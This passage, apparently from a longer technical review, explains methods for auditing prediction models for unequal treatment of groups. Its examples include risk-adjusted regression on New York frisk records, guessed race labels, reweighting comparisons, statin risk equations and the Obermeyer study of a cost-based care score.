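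2. The auditor compares decisions between groups at equal estimated risk, using a regression of this form:

 log-odds of being flagged = θ(group) + g(estimated risk)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The function g describes how decisions respond to risk, and the difference in θ between two groups is the gap that risk doesn't explain. In the billing example, group A's odds of being flagged are 3.3 times group B's at the same risk. When decisions follow a threshold, the chance of being flagged jumps at that threshold, so sorting people into narrow bands of risk is better than assuming g is a straight line.

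3. The auditor tests how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to overturn the result. The people making the decisions may have known something that the records omit, such as how ill a patient looked.

The risk estimate in step 1 has to be independent of the model under audit. A model that applies one threshold to its own scores always treats patients with equal scores alike, so it would pass any test that used those scores as the risk estimate.

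The outcome may also be known only for some people. A hospital learns whether a patient has diabetes only if somebody orders a test. The auditor can fit the risk model to the tested patients and apply it to the rest, but this assumes that doctors chose whom to test based on recorded facts. The auditor will also underestimate the risk that flagged patients had before treatment if they receive a drug that works, because fewer of them will fall ill.

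### The test on police records

The team tried the method on New York police officers' decisions about whether to frisk pedestrians they had stopped. A frisk has one clear purpose, to find weapons, and the records show whether the officer found one. The data covered 2.2 million stops from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic ones.

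The researchers fitted a risk model to the frisks of 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate the chance that each person stopped in 2010 or 2011 had a weapon. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to White pedestrians.

| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Every recorded covariate | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
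| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The researchers excluded obvious surrogates for group membership, such as hair and eye colour, and controlled for all the remaining covariates. Most of the gap disappeared. Removing the obvious surrogates was not enough, because the remaining covariates included some, such as "furtive movements", that officers recorded at different rates for different groups but that hardly predicted a weapon.

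Controlling for risk made the gap in frisk rates larger than it was with no controls. Among the pedestrians officers stopped, the estimated chance of carrying a weapon was 2.7% for White pedestrians, 1.5% for Black pedestrians and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked White pedestrians most often. But they frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time.

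The true gap in real data is unknown, so the team also simulated 10 million stops in which the chance of a frisk did not depend on race, given the other covariates. At equal risk, Black pedestrians still had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked and Hispanic pedestrians 1.7 times, because the simulated officers relied on covariates that predicted risk poorly. A regression that controlled for every covariate found almost no gap. Risk-adjusted regression on a sample of 100,000 stops recovered the true odds ratios almost exactly.

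In the third step, the researchers assumed a hidden yes-or-no factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that could be as common as necessary in each group. To check whether this test was severe enough, they deleted 20 recorded circumstances from the simulated data, and the resulting range of estimates still contained the true gap. In the real data, Black and Hispanic pedestrians remained more likely to be frisked across the whole range. A hidden factor changes the estimates much only if it is common, related to both the outcome and the decision, and unevenly spread between groups, and few factors meet all these conditions.

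The current version of the method replaces the hidden factor with a single number, the average distance between people's true and estimated risks. An algorithm finds the largest and smallest gaps that errors of that size could produce, while keeping the true risks consistent with the outcomes seen among the people who were searched. The auditor can raise the number until the range of gaps includes zero, then ask whether errors that large are plausible.

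Risk may not be the only legitimate reason for a medical decision. A high-risk patient may be allergic to the drug, for example, and the auditor can control for such factors separately. But doing so can let included-variable bias back in. In the police results, the fall from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians might mean that location justified some of the frisks, or that location was acting as a surrogate for ethnicity.

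The gap between groups can also change direction as risk rises. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but among high-risk pedestrians they frisked Black people more often. A medical model could likewise give healthy women too many false alarms and miss very ill women, and the two errors would partly cancel out in a single average. Plotting the share flagged against estimated risk for each group would show both errors.

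### When the recorded outcome is biased

The method depends on the outcome being recorded correctly, and many diagnoses are less reliable than a record of whether a weapon was found. If doctors miss the outcome in a third of the women who have it but in none of the men, a woman whose true risk is 45% has an estimated risk of 30%. A hospital that treated men above a true risk of 30% but women only above 45% would pass the audit, because it would treat men and women with the same estimated risk alike. A hospital that treated everyone above a true risk of 30% would appear to favour women.

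The third step doesn't solve this because it requires the true risks to agree with the recorded outcomes, so if the records are wrong, it can rule out the correct answer. The problem is worst when the outcome is somebody's opinion. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes it in hiring, university admissions and content moderation, where true quality is hard to observe and models usually learn from past human evaluations. A doctor's diagnosis made without a test is a similar judgement.

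Biased outcomes also undermine the advice to use all available data. Zanger-Tishler et al. (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare the error of a risk score with and without an additional variable when the score is fitted to an imperfect outcome. Adding the variable spreads the scores out, which reduces the error only if the extra spread follows the true outcome closely enough.

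In the invented hospital, such under-recording lowers the apparent risk of women with the condition from 30% to 20%. A model without sex predicts a 27% risk for all 600 patients with the condition, which is 3 points too low. A model that includes sex is correct for the 400 men but 10 points too low for the 200 women, and its mean squared error is three times as large. An auditor who doubts that the outcome was recorded accurately should therefore be wary of adding variables that mainly reveal a patient's group.

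### When the auditor has to guess the group

Auditors also need to know which group each patient belongs to. Kallus, Mao and Zhou note in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) that American health plans and care providers lack race and ethnicity data on most of their members and patients, because the data are expensive to collect and people fear discrimination. Researchers often guess race and ethnicity from surname and address instead.

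The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group and adjusts it by the share of each group that lives in the person's area. If people with a surname are split evenly between two groups, but the area is home to 0.6% of the first group's population and 0.2% of the second's, the person has a 75% chance of belonging to the first group. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which fails when relatives live near each other.

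Kallus and colleagues prove that guessing race from address generally can't determine the size of a gap between groups, however many patients the auditor has. The auditor has one dataset with decisions and addresses, and another with addresses and race, but none with decisions and race together. Suppose every patient belongs to group A or group B, and a model flags 40% of patients in a neighbourhood that is 90% A and 20% in an equally large neighbourhood that is 10% A. Weighting each patient by the chance of belonging to each group gives flag rates of 38% for A and 22% for B, a gap of 16 points. But the same data are consistent with rates of 50% for A and 10% for B, and also with 30% for both, so the true gap could be anything from 0 to 40 points.

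The researchers therefore recommend reporting the whole range. It can still show that a gap exists if it is narrow, but a wide range is a reason not to draw conclusions. Better surrogates and additional assumptions narrowed the ranges in their case studies of mortgage lending and dosing of the blood thinner warfarin.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured this distortion in the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, so guesses about race could be checked. They guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and address, and were right for 81% of voters. But of the voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as White.

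They then compared car insurance premiums, giving each voter the average price for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. When they used reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. They calculated that mislabelling, which mixes the groups, would by itself shrink the gap to $1.71, but an audit that used the guessed labels in the ordinary way found a gap of $3.42.

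The mistakes were related to premiums because the method tends to assign people the race that predominates in their area, and premiums also vary by area. It is more likely to label White voters as Black in mostly Black areas with high premiums, and Black voters as White in mostly White areas with low premiums. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by guessed race ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74). For Asian voters, the two adjusted figures were almost the same.

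This is a severe test, since in these data race could affect the premium only through area, age and sex. But many health outcomes also vary by neighbourhood, and an auditor who has only guessed labels can't tell whether errors in those labels have shrunk or inflated the gap.

### When the list of surrogates is wrong

Risk-adjusted regression does not require auditors to name the surrogates, unlike audits that alter suspected variables and check whether the predictions change. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit of the latter kind on simulated patients, so they knew the cause of every gap.

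They simulated 16 diseases with three cohorts of 12,000 patients each, giving 48 runs for each kind of bias. In some runs they raised the disadvantaged group's values in surrogate columns after setting the outcomes, which made the model's predictions misleading without changing patients' true risk. In others they corrupted about 40% of uninsured patients' outcome labels. The models never received the sensitive characteristics themselves.

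The diagnostic replaces the surrogate columns with values typical of the reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It also measures how much predictions and recorded outcomes disagree in the affected group. It compares both results with those from a copy of the cohort that has no added bias, and attributes the bias to the model or the labels depending on which measure has risen more. It identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled runs, including the 48 with no added bias, before the researchers tested it under conditions that violated its assumptions.

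| What was wrong in the 48 runs | Blamed the model | Blamed the labels | Found no material disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, correct list of surrogates | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Model only, list of unrelated columns | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Model and labels together | 21 | 27 | 0 |

The diagnostic never identified the real cause when it used the wrong list of columns. The auditor would have no warning, because a clean result looks the same whether the model is unbiased or the list is wrong. The 12 runs that identified the labels as the cause could do more harm than the clean results, because they would lead a hospital to correct its records while the faulty model stayed in use. The diagnostic could identify only one cause when both were present.

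Even the perfect score depended on an unbiased copy of the cohort, which no hospital has. In the simulated diabetes data, replacing the surrogate columns moved predictions by an average of 0.28 in that copy and 0.40 in the biased cohort, so most of the movement reflected differences in true risk that the surrogates also captured. Without the copy, an auditor could not know how much movement to expect without bias.

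An audit can also find no significant gap because a group is too small. For each of 16 diseases, Roy and colleagues measured the gaps in false negative and false positive rates between age groups and took the larger one. These gaps averaged 11 points, and none was statistically significant. But the smallest group had so few patients with the outcome that the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. For 12 of the 15 characteristics they tested, the average gap was smaller than the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. They recommend that auditors choose and justify the list of surrogates before the audit, then publish it with the results and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

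## Simulated populations: comparing groups after matching their make-up

Roy and colleagues' audit needed an unbiased copy of each cohort, which no hospital has. But a hospital can reweight its whole patient population to match the make-up of one group, then check whether the model performs the same on the reweighted population as on the group itself. Pfohl and colleagues developed this kind of comparison and tried it on simulated populations, where they knew how the groups differed. The meaning of a performance gap that remains after reweighting depends on how the groups differ, so they began by drawing each kind of difference as a causal graph.

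### Which adjustment explains a gap

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Pfohl and colleagues' graphs contain the patient's covariates, the outcome and the group. A two-headed arrow links the group to the other variables and stands for an unrecorded factor that differs between groups, such as working conditions or access to care. Sex and race are not shown as causes of anything.

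Covariates can be causes or effects of the outcome. In a model that predicts heart attacks, covariates such as smoking are causes, and groups can differ by covariate shift, outcome shift or both. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms and scan findings that the model uses. The simple cases are then label shift, where the disease is more common in one group but produces the same findings in both groups, and presentation shift, where the disease is equally common in both groups but produces different findings.

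The table shows which variable an auditor has to equalise between the groups for a gap in performance to disappear.

| How the groups differ | Model without the group variable | Best possible model with the group variable |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Covariates (or predicted risk, if the model is the best possible) | Covariates or predicted risk |
| Label shift | Outcome | Predicted risk |
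| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of the three | Predicted risk |

Matching the groups on predicted risk works throughout the last column because the best possible model is calibrated within each group. Any gap in its average performance therefore comes from one group having more patients at certain levels of risk.

Under label shift, comparing only error rates can miss inaccurate risk estimates. In Paulus and Kent's example, a test has equal error rates in two groups, but the outcome is more common in one of them. If the groups are the same size, a model that uses only the test result gives everyone who tests positive a risk of 57%, although the true risk is 63% in the group where the outcome is more common and 50% in the other.

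Selection into the data is harder to deal with. In one of the simulations, patients with the outcome had an 80% chance of entering the data and patients without it had a 40% chance. A patient with a true risk of 20% then appears to have a risk of 33%, whichever group they belong to. In another simulation, patients without the outcome entered 80% of the time in both groups, while patients with it entered 50% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. For patients with a true risk of 20%, a model fitted to these data would predict about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. The reweighting can't reveal this, because the predictions match the outcome rates in the selected data.

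### The weighted comparison

The method needs a measure of performance m for each patient, such as 1 if the model misclassifies the patient and 0 if it doesn't. It also needs a variable V to control for, which can be the covariates, the outcome or the predicted risk. For a group a, the auditor calculates

M = weighted average of m over the whole population, with weights P(A = a | V)

T = E[m | A = a] − M

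Here A is a patient's group and E[m | A = a] is the model's average performance on group a. The weight is the probability that a patient with a given value of V belongs to group a. When V is the covariates, this probability is the propensity score that the St Louis team used for matching.

In the invented hospital, each of the 600 patients with the condition gets a weight of 1/3 and each of the 1,400 without it gets a weight of 4/7, the same scores as in the matching example. The weighted population then has 200 patients with the condition and 800 without it, the same make-up as the women.

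The table applies the method twice. In the first two columns, the condition carries a 30% risk for both sexes. In the last two, it carries a 50% risk for women, and the hospital still flags everyone who has it.

| | Same risk: men | Same risk: women | Higher risk for women: men | Higher risk for women: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share misclassified | 31% | 18% | 31% | 14% |
| Share misclassified in the reweighted population (M) | 31% | 18% | 28.3% | 16.7% |
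| T | 0 | 0 | +2.7 points | −2.7 points |

In the first case, the condition explains the whole 13-point gap. In the second, a gap remains, so the same covariates must mean something different for women and men.

The sign of T does not show which group the model harms. The women's T is negative, which looks like an advantage because m counts errors, but the model underestimates their risk. Without sex among its inputs, it gives everyone with the condition a risk of 37%, which is 13 points too low for the women and 7 points too high for the men. The women have fewer errors only because more of the flagged women fall ill, so fewer of them count as false alarms. At a threshold of 40%, the model would flag nobody, women with a 50% risk would go untreated, and their T would be +2.7 points. T is evidence that the groups differ in how covariates relate to the outcome. To find out who is harmed, the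 auditor has to compare predicted with actual risk in each group, especially near the threshold.

T also understates the difference between women and men, because the reweighted population includes the women. Reweighting only the men gives 18%, 4 points above the women's 14%. The method reduces this difference to 2.7 points because a third of the patients with the condition are women. A group that makes up most of the population is compared largely with itself, so its T will be small even if it differs a lot from everyone else.

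Pfohl and colleagues accept this in return for stable weights, which always lie between 0 and 1. Weighting one group to match another directly means dividing by the probability of group membership, so a few unusual patients can dominate the result. Pfohl and colleagues' method also keeps patients whom matching would discard, such as women having a hysterectomy, but these patients contribute nothing to T. Researchers working with chest X-rays have resampled the test set until the groups had the same make-up, which serves the same purpose as weighting.

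If the model includes sex, it can correctly predict a 50% risk for women with the condition and a 30% risk for men with it. Controlling for the condition still leaves a T of −2.7 points for women, but controlling for predicted risk brings T to zero. The −2.7-point gap is then a real difference that the model has captured correctly.

### Simulated patients and two census tasks

Pfohl and colleagues simulated 70,000 patients for each kind of shift, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000. They compared models without the group variable, models with it, and separate models for each group. The results agreed with the theory. For models without the group variable, controlling for the covariates removed the gap only under covariate shift or where the covariates revealed the group. Controlling for the outcome removed it only under label shift.

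The simulated differences were large, though. Under outcome shift, a higher value of the covariate raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. Real differences are usually subtler, and a test on a few hundred patients could easily miss them.

The same simulations support the simpler test of adding the group variable to see whether predictions improve. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, improved in every setting except covariate shift and the case where the covariates already revealed the group. Sensitivity and specificity were less useful because one often rose while the other fell.

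A small improvement in average error can hide a large error for some patients. In the invented hospital, where the condition carries a 50% risk for women, adding sex to the model lowers the mean squared error across all 2,000 patients only from 0.103 to 0.100, but it corrects the 13-point underestimate for the 200 women with the condition. Like risk-adjusted regression, the test assumes the recorded outcomes are correct.

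The researchers then used census survey records from California to predict two outcomes by race and ethnicity: whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. Including race and ethnicity as a variable did little to improve the income predictions, and differences in covariates explained much of the gap in performance between groups, even though 50% of White people and 20% of Hispanic people in the data earned more than $50,000. For insurance, including the variable improved predictions for nearly every group, and the covariates generally did not explain the performance gaps. People of different races or ethnicities had different chances of having public insurance even when their recorded age, income and disability status were the same. One possible reason is that the covariates include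 a person's own income, while eligibility often depends on household income.

In the income task, a smaller problem affected the "Other" group, which combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. At the same predicted chance, their actual rate differed from that of the population as a whole. Adding the group variable to the shared model did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fitted the group poorly because the group was so small (8,910 of about 950,000 people).

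### When a T of zero is misleading

A bad model can pass the test. Suppose a programming error makes the invented hospital flag everyone without the condition instead of everyone with it. If the condition carries the same risk for both sexes, the hospital misclassifies 82% of women and 69% of men. The population reweighted to the women's make-up also has an error rate of 82%, so T is zero. Under covariate shift, T is zero for any model that ignores the group, however inaccurate, because T measures only whether patients with the same covariates get the same performance.

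This matters most when a model fits one group badly because it saw too few such patients in training. If the errors occur at covariate values common in that group, the auditor will conclude that the group's make-up explains them. The billing code in the earlier example causes the same problem, because T is zero once the auditor controls for it. Controlling for predicted risk instead does not solve this, since even a poor model's predictions can mean the same thing in every group.

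The test also breaks down when covariates reveal the group, which Pfohl and colleagues call subgroup separability. The best prediction without the group variable is an average of the groups' own risks:

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a | X)

Here Y is the outcome, X is the covariates and the sum runs over the groups. If the covariates make it almost certain that a patient is a woman, nearly all the weight falls on the women's risk. In the invented hospital, a model that had height and ideal body weight could infer each patient's sex. Even without the sex field, it would predict 50% for women with the condition and 30% for men with it. Adding sex would then improve nothing, and reweighting would compare women only with women. Both tests would give the result expected under covariate shift, although the condition is far more dangerous for women.

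In the simulation of this case, the groups' average covariate values were four standard deviations apart, so a single cut-off halfway between them would put 98% of patients in the correct group. Models with and without the group variable performed alike, and differences in the covariates explained every gap between the groups.

The predictions are accurate in this situation, so patients may not be harmed. But an auditor who concludes that sex plays no part in the model would be wrong. The test would also find nothing if the model had wrongly learned from under-recorded outcomes that women have lower risk. This problem is more likely with hospital records containing hundreds of variables than with a short list of risk factors, so an auditor should first check how well the covariates predict the group.

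### Finding the affected patients and the missing ones

A single T for each group can also hide a large difference that affects only some of its members. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, where a model performs worse after moving from one place to another. Its method, SHIFT, lets the user set the smallest subgroup and smallest loss of performance worth finding. It uses part of the data to propose a subgroup for which the model's performance may have fallen, and the rest to test whether covariate shift or outcome shift has reduced performance there. If so, it searches for a few variables that could explain the change.

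Researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned readmission, trained at an academic hospital and then used at a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The tests identified the number of emergency department visits as the main variable behind both covariate and outcome shift. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup, so part of the apparent difference between the two patient populations came from data processing.

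In a simulation where outcome shift affected only a subgroup, SHIFT detected the shift 56% of the time. That is better than the 26% achieved by the better of two existing tests, but it still missed many shifts. SHIFT searches for the variables responsible by elimination, keeping each one unless the data rule it out. In a small dataset, it is likely to keep many variables that aren't responsible.

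Patients who never entered the data need a different approach. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, estimate a model's worst possible average error in the wider population. They first reweight the data by characteristics whose distribution in that population is known, such as income. For other characteristics that affect who enters the data, such as employment status, they know only the averages and variances, so they assume for each kind of patient the value that would make such patients most common.

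They tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American research programme, by simulating the kind of selection that produces hospital records. The true error stayed within the estimated limit in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best existing method. The limit was also fairly close to the true error, so it could help people decide whether to use a model.

However, the method assumes that the outcome does not itself affect who enters the data once the other characteristics are known, so it does not apply to the simulated case where two patients with a 20% risk got predictions of 14% and 7%. The method also limits only the average error across all patients and does not show which group the error would affect.

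### Statins and equal error rates

Statins lower cholesterol and the risk of heart attacks and strokes. American guidelines recommend them partly based on a patient's predicted ten-year risk, so they are a useful test case for what happens when developers remove a gap in error rates without asking whether it reflects real differences between patients.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, judged risk models by net benefit. In its usual form, this is the share of all patients whom the model correctly flags, minus a penalty for those whom it wrongly flags:

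net benefit = true positives/N − false positives/N × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats everyone above a 20% risk accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive subtracts a quarter of what a true positive adds. At that threshold, the invented hospital's original rule correctly flags 60 of the 1,000 women and wrongly flags 140, a net benefit of 60 − 35 = 25 per 1,000. Lowering the women's false negative rate to match the men's would mean flagging 400 more women at a 5% risk. The net benefit would become 80 − 130 = −50 per 1,000, so the women would be better off if the hospital treated none of them.

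For statins, the researchers assumed that treatment cuts every patient's risk by 27.5%. At a ten-year risk of 7.5%, where guidelines start to class patients as intermediate-risk, treating 100 people prevents about two heart attacks or strokes over ten years. The researchers assumed this benefit just outweighs the harms.

Researchers trained models on insurance records of 5.8 million Americans and added a penalty for differences in error rates between groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. As they strengthened the penalty, the error rates converged, but the models became worse at ranking patients in every group. With a strong penalty, the predictions bunched around the average risk of about 11%, which overestimated the risk of healthy patients and underestimated that of the sickest. This moved people with little to gain above the 7.5% threshold and people in serious danger below the 20%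 threshold for high risk. Net benefit fell in every group.

Weak penalties slightly improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk. Adjusting the thresholds for the miscalibration recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates then differed between groups as much as before or more. After such adjustments, ordinary training on everyone gave every group at least as much benefit as any alternative, including separate models for each group and methods that favour the group with the worst results.

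These conclusions depend on outcomes being recorded equally well in every group and on having enough statins for everyone who qualifies. The records are also incomplete because more than 80% of patients left the insurance scheme, died or started a statin within ten years, before any heart attack or stroke was recorded. The researchers therefore estimated ten-year risk by giving the remaining patients more weight.

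Net benefit can also show what a group loses when a model leaves out the group variable. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 British volunteers. Their adapted measure takes the number of people per 10,000 who would stay free of the disease without a prevention programme and adds the programme's net gain. For Asian participants, the figure was 9,380 without a programme and 9,435 when people were enrolled using a model that included ethnicity. A model without ethnicity underestimated their risk, and the gain of 55 shrank by 32.

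### The PREVENT equations

The older American calculator, the pooled cohort equations, used different formulas for Black and White patients. A 2026 guideline replaced it with the PREVENT equations, which leave out race and add kidney function. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of this change using a national health survey of 24,199 adults. The median predicted risk was 6.0% with the old equations and 2.5% with PREVENT. The guideline partly offset this drop by lowering the threshold for its strongest recommendation from 7.5% to 5%.

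The table shows the change in the share of adults who take a statin or qualify for one. The weaker recommendation starts at a ten-year risk of 3% and also covers adults under 60 with a thirty-year risk of at least 10%.

| Group | Strongest recommendation | Including the weaker recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 points | +6.2 points |
| White | −1.5 points | +12.5 points |
| Hispanic | −1.1 points | +12.1 points |
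| Asian | −0.9 points | +11.0 points |
| Men | −4.0 points | +11.7 points |
| Women | +0.6 points | +11.4 points |

Diao and colleagues think Black adults lost the most because PREVENT dropped the race term, which had raised their predicted risk. They worry that this will widen gaps in treatment, since Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease more often than White Americans and already receive statins less often than guidelines recommend. But the change in numbers can't show which calculator is biased. PREVENT may correct an overestimate of Black patients' risk in the old equations, or it may underestimate their risk, in which case some people will miss a treatment that would help them.

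Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*, a summary of American Heart Association guidance, explains that PREVENT omits race and ethnicity because they did not improve its predictions. We would expect this result from the test of adding the group variable under covariate shift. Covariates that reveal race could produce the same result, but PREVENT uses only a few common measurements, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, which are unlikely to identify a patient's race with much certainty.

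*Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested PREVENT on independent data from 127,151 patients with complete records at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. PREVENT was good at ranking patients by risk and performed consistently across demographic and socioeconomic groups. It modestly underestimated risk, and adapting it to local patients hardly improved its calibration. The consistency across groups makes a large error specific to Black patients less likely, though one health system may not represent the country.

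In 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues reached a less favourable view in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* by looking at rankings across groups. They measured how often PREVENT predicts a higher risk for the patient who has a heart attack or stroke sooner. When they compared patients only with others of the same race, the results for Black, White and Asian patients were almost identical, between 0.77 and 0.78. When they counted every pair that included at least one member of a group, the result was 0.84 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for other patients.

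A version of the measure that ignores timing gave the opposite order, 0.71 for Hispanic patients and 0.79 for others. For patients with public insurance, the two versions gave 0.63 and 0.83. Wang and colleagues treat such gaps as disparities in the model's performance but don't explain why the two versions disagree. Neither version adjusts for the groups' make-up, and even a model that predicted every risk correctly would score differently in groups with different ages and illnesses.

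The results of these comparisons also depend on how researchers define the groups. Kaiser Permanente's *Study evaluates heart disease risk prediction across Asian ethnicities* reports that PREVENT predicted risk well overall in Asian, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander adults, but that its accuracy varied between Asian ethnic groups, with consistent over- and underestimates. The researchers warn, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), that combining Asian and Pacific Islander adults into one category may hide differences in calibration. For example, if a model overestimates risk by two points for half the people in a merged category and underestimates it by two points for the other half, the category as a whole will look perfectly calibrated.

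## Predicting health needs from costs: a real difference in the wrong outcome

The checks described so far work only if the records include the outcome that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed how using a stand-in outcome failed in a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems ration places by predicted risk. Industry estimates suggest that health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The score in the study predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from the previous year's insurance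 claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Predicting costs was a reasonable choice because insurers record costs accurately, sicker patients generally receive more care, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

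### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. They had the scores, the model's inputs and the patients' later health records, which outside auditors of commercial products rarely get. They counted a score R as unbiased for an outcome Y if Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

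E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

They ran this test first with cost as Y and then with health, which they measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions in the year the score was predicting.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
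| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost, but at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Their illnesses were also more severe. At the same score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

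This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some conditions cost more to treat than others, but the gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to appointments even with insurance, and that distrust or doctors' behaviour also reduces the care Black patients receive. Unnecessary care for White patients could also explain some of the gap, but cost would still be a poor measure of need.

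An auditor who looked only at who was selected might have wrongly concluded that the score favoured Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients were above it.

The methods in the earlier sections would also have missed the problem. The model has no race field to swap or delete, and patients matched on their claims data get the same predictions. Risk-adjusted regression would find equal treatment if the auditor measured risk by expected cost. The score would pass these tests because the difference in costs was real and the model predicted it accurately. The bias came from using cost to decide who needed care, and only a second measure of need revealed it.

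### Retraining on other outcomes

To estimate how many Black patients the score left out, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients actually had in the year being predicted, so this figure doesn't show what a better model would achieve.

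Retraining gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. None used race as an input. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, using data held back from training.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
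|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients among those selected was almost twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total costs. A developer comparing only the models' accuracy might miss this difference, because all three found patients with high costs and many illnesses. The model trained on chronic conditions also captured nearly as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total costs, so a hospital trying to prevent emergencies would have lost little by switching.

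Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with the same score. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019, they hoped to include such improvements in a later version of the product.

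### The assumption behind a stand-in outcome

Comparing several outcomes shows that the choice between them matters, but it doesn't show which one is right. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal graphs to state the assumption that makes a stand-in for the true outcome unbiased. When the true outcome causes the stand-in, as illness causes costs, the stand-in is unbiased if it has the same distribution in every group among people with the same true outcome. Cost fails this condition because equally ill Black and White patients have different costs. When the stand-in comes first, the condition is reversed, so blood pressure would be an unbiased stand-in for later strokes if people with the same blood pressure had the same risk of stroke in every group.

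If a score is unequally calibrated across groups for an unbiased stand-in of the first kind, it must also be unequally calibrated for the true outcome. But equal calibration for the stand-in doesn't guarantee equal calibration for the true outcome, because noise in the stand-in can hide a difference. In a simulation, Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model on a biased stand-in and tested it on two unbiased ones. Both tests showed unequal calibration, but the gap was smaller on the noisier stand-in.

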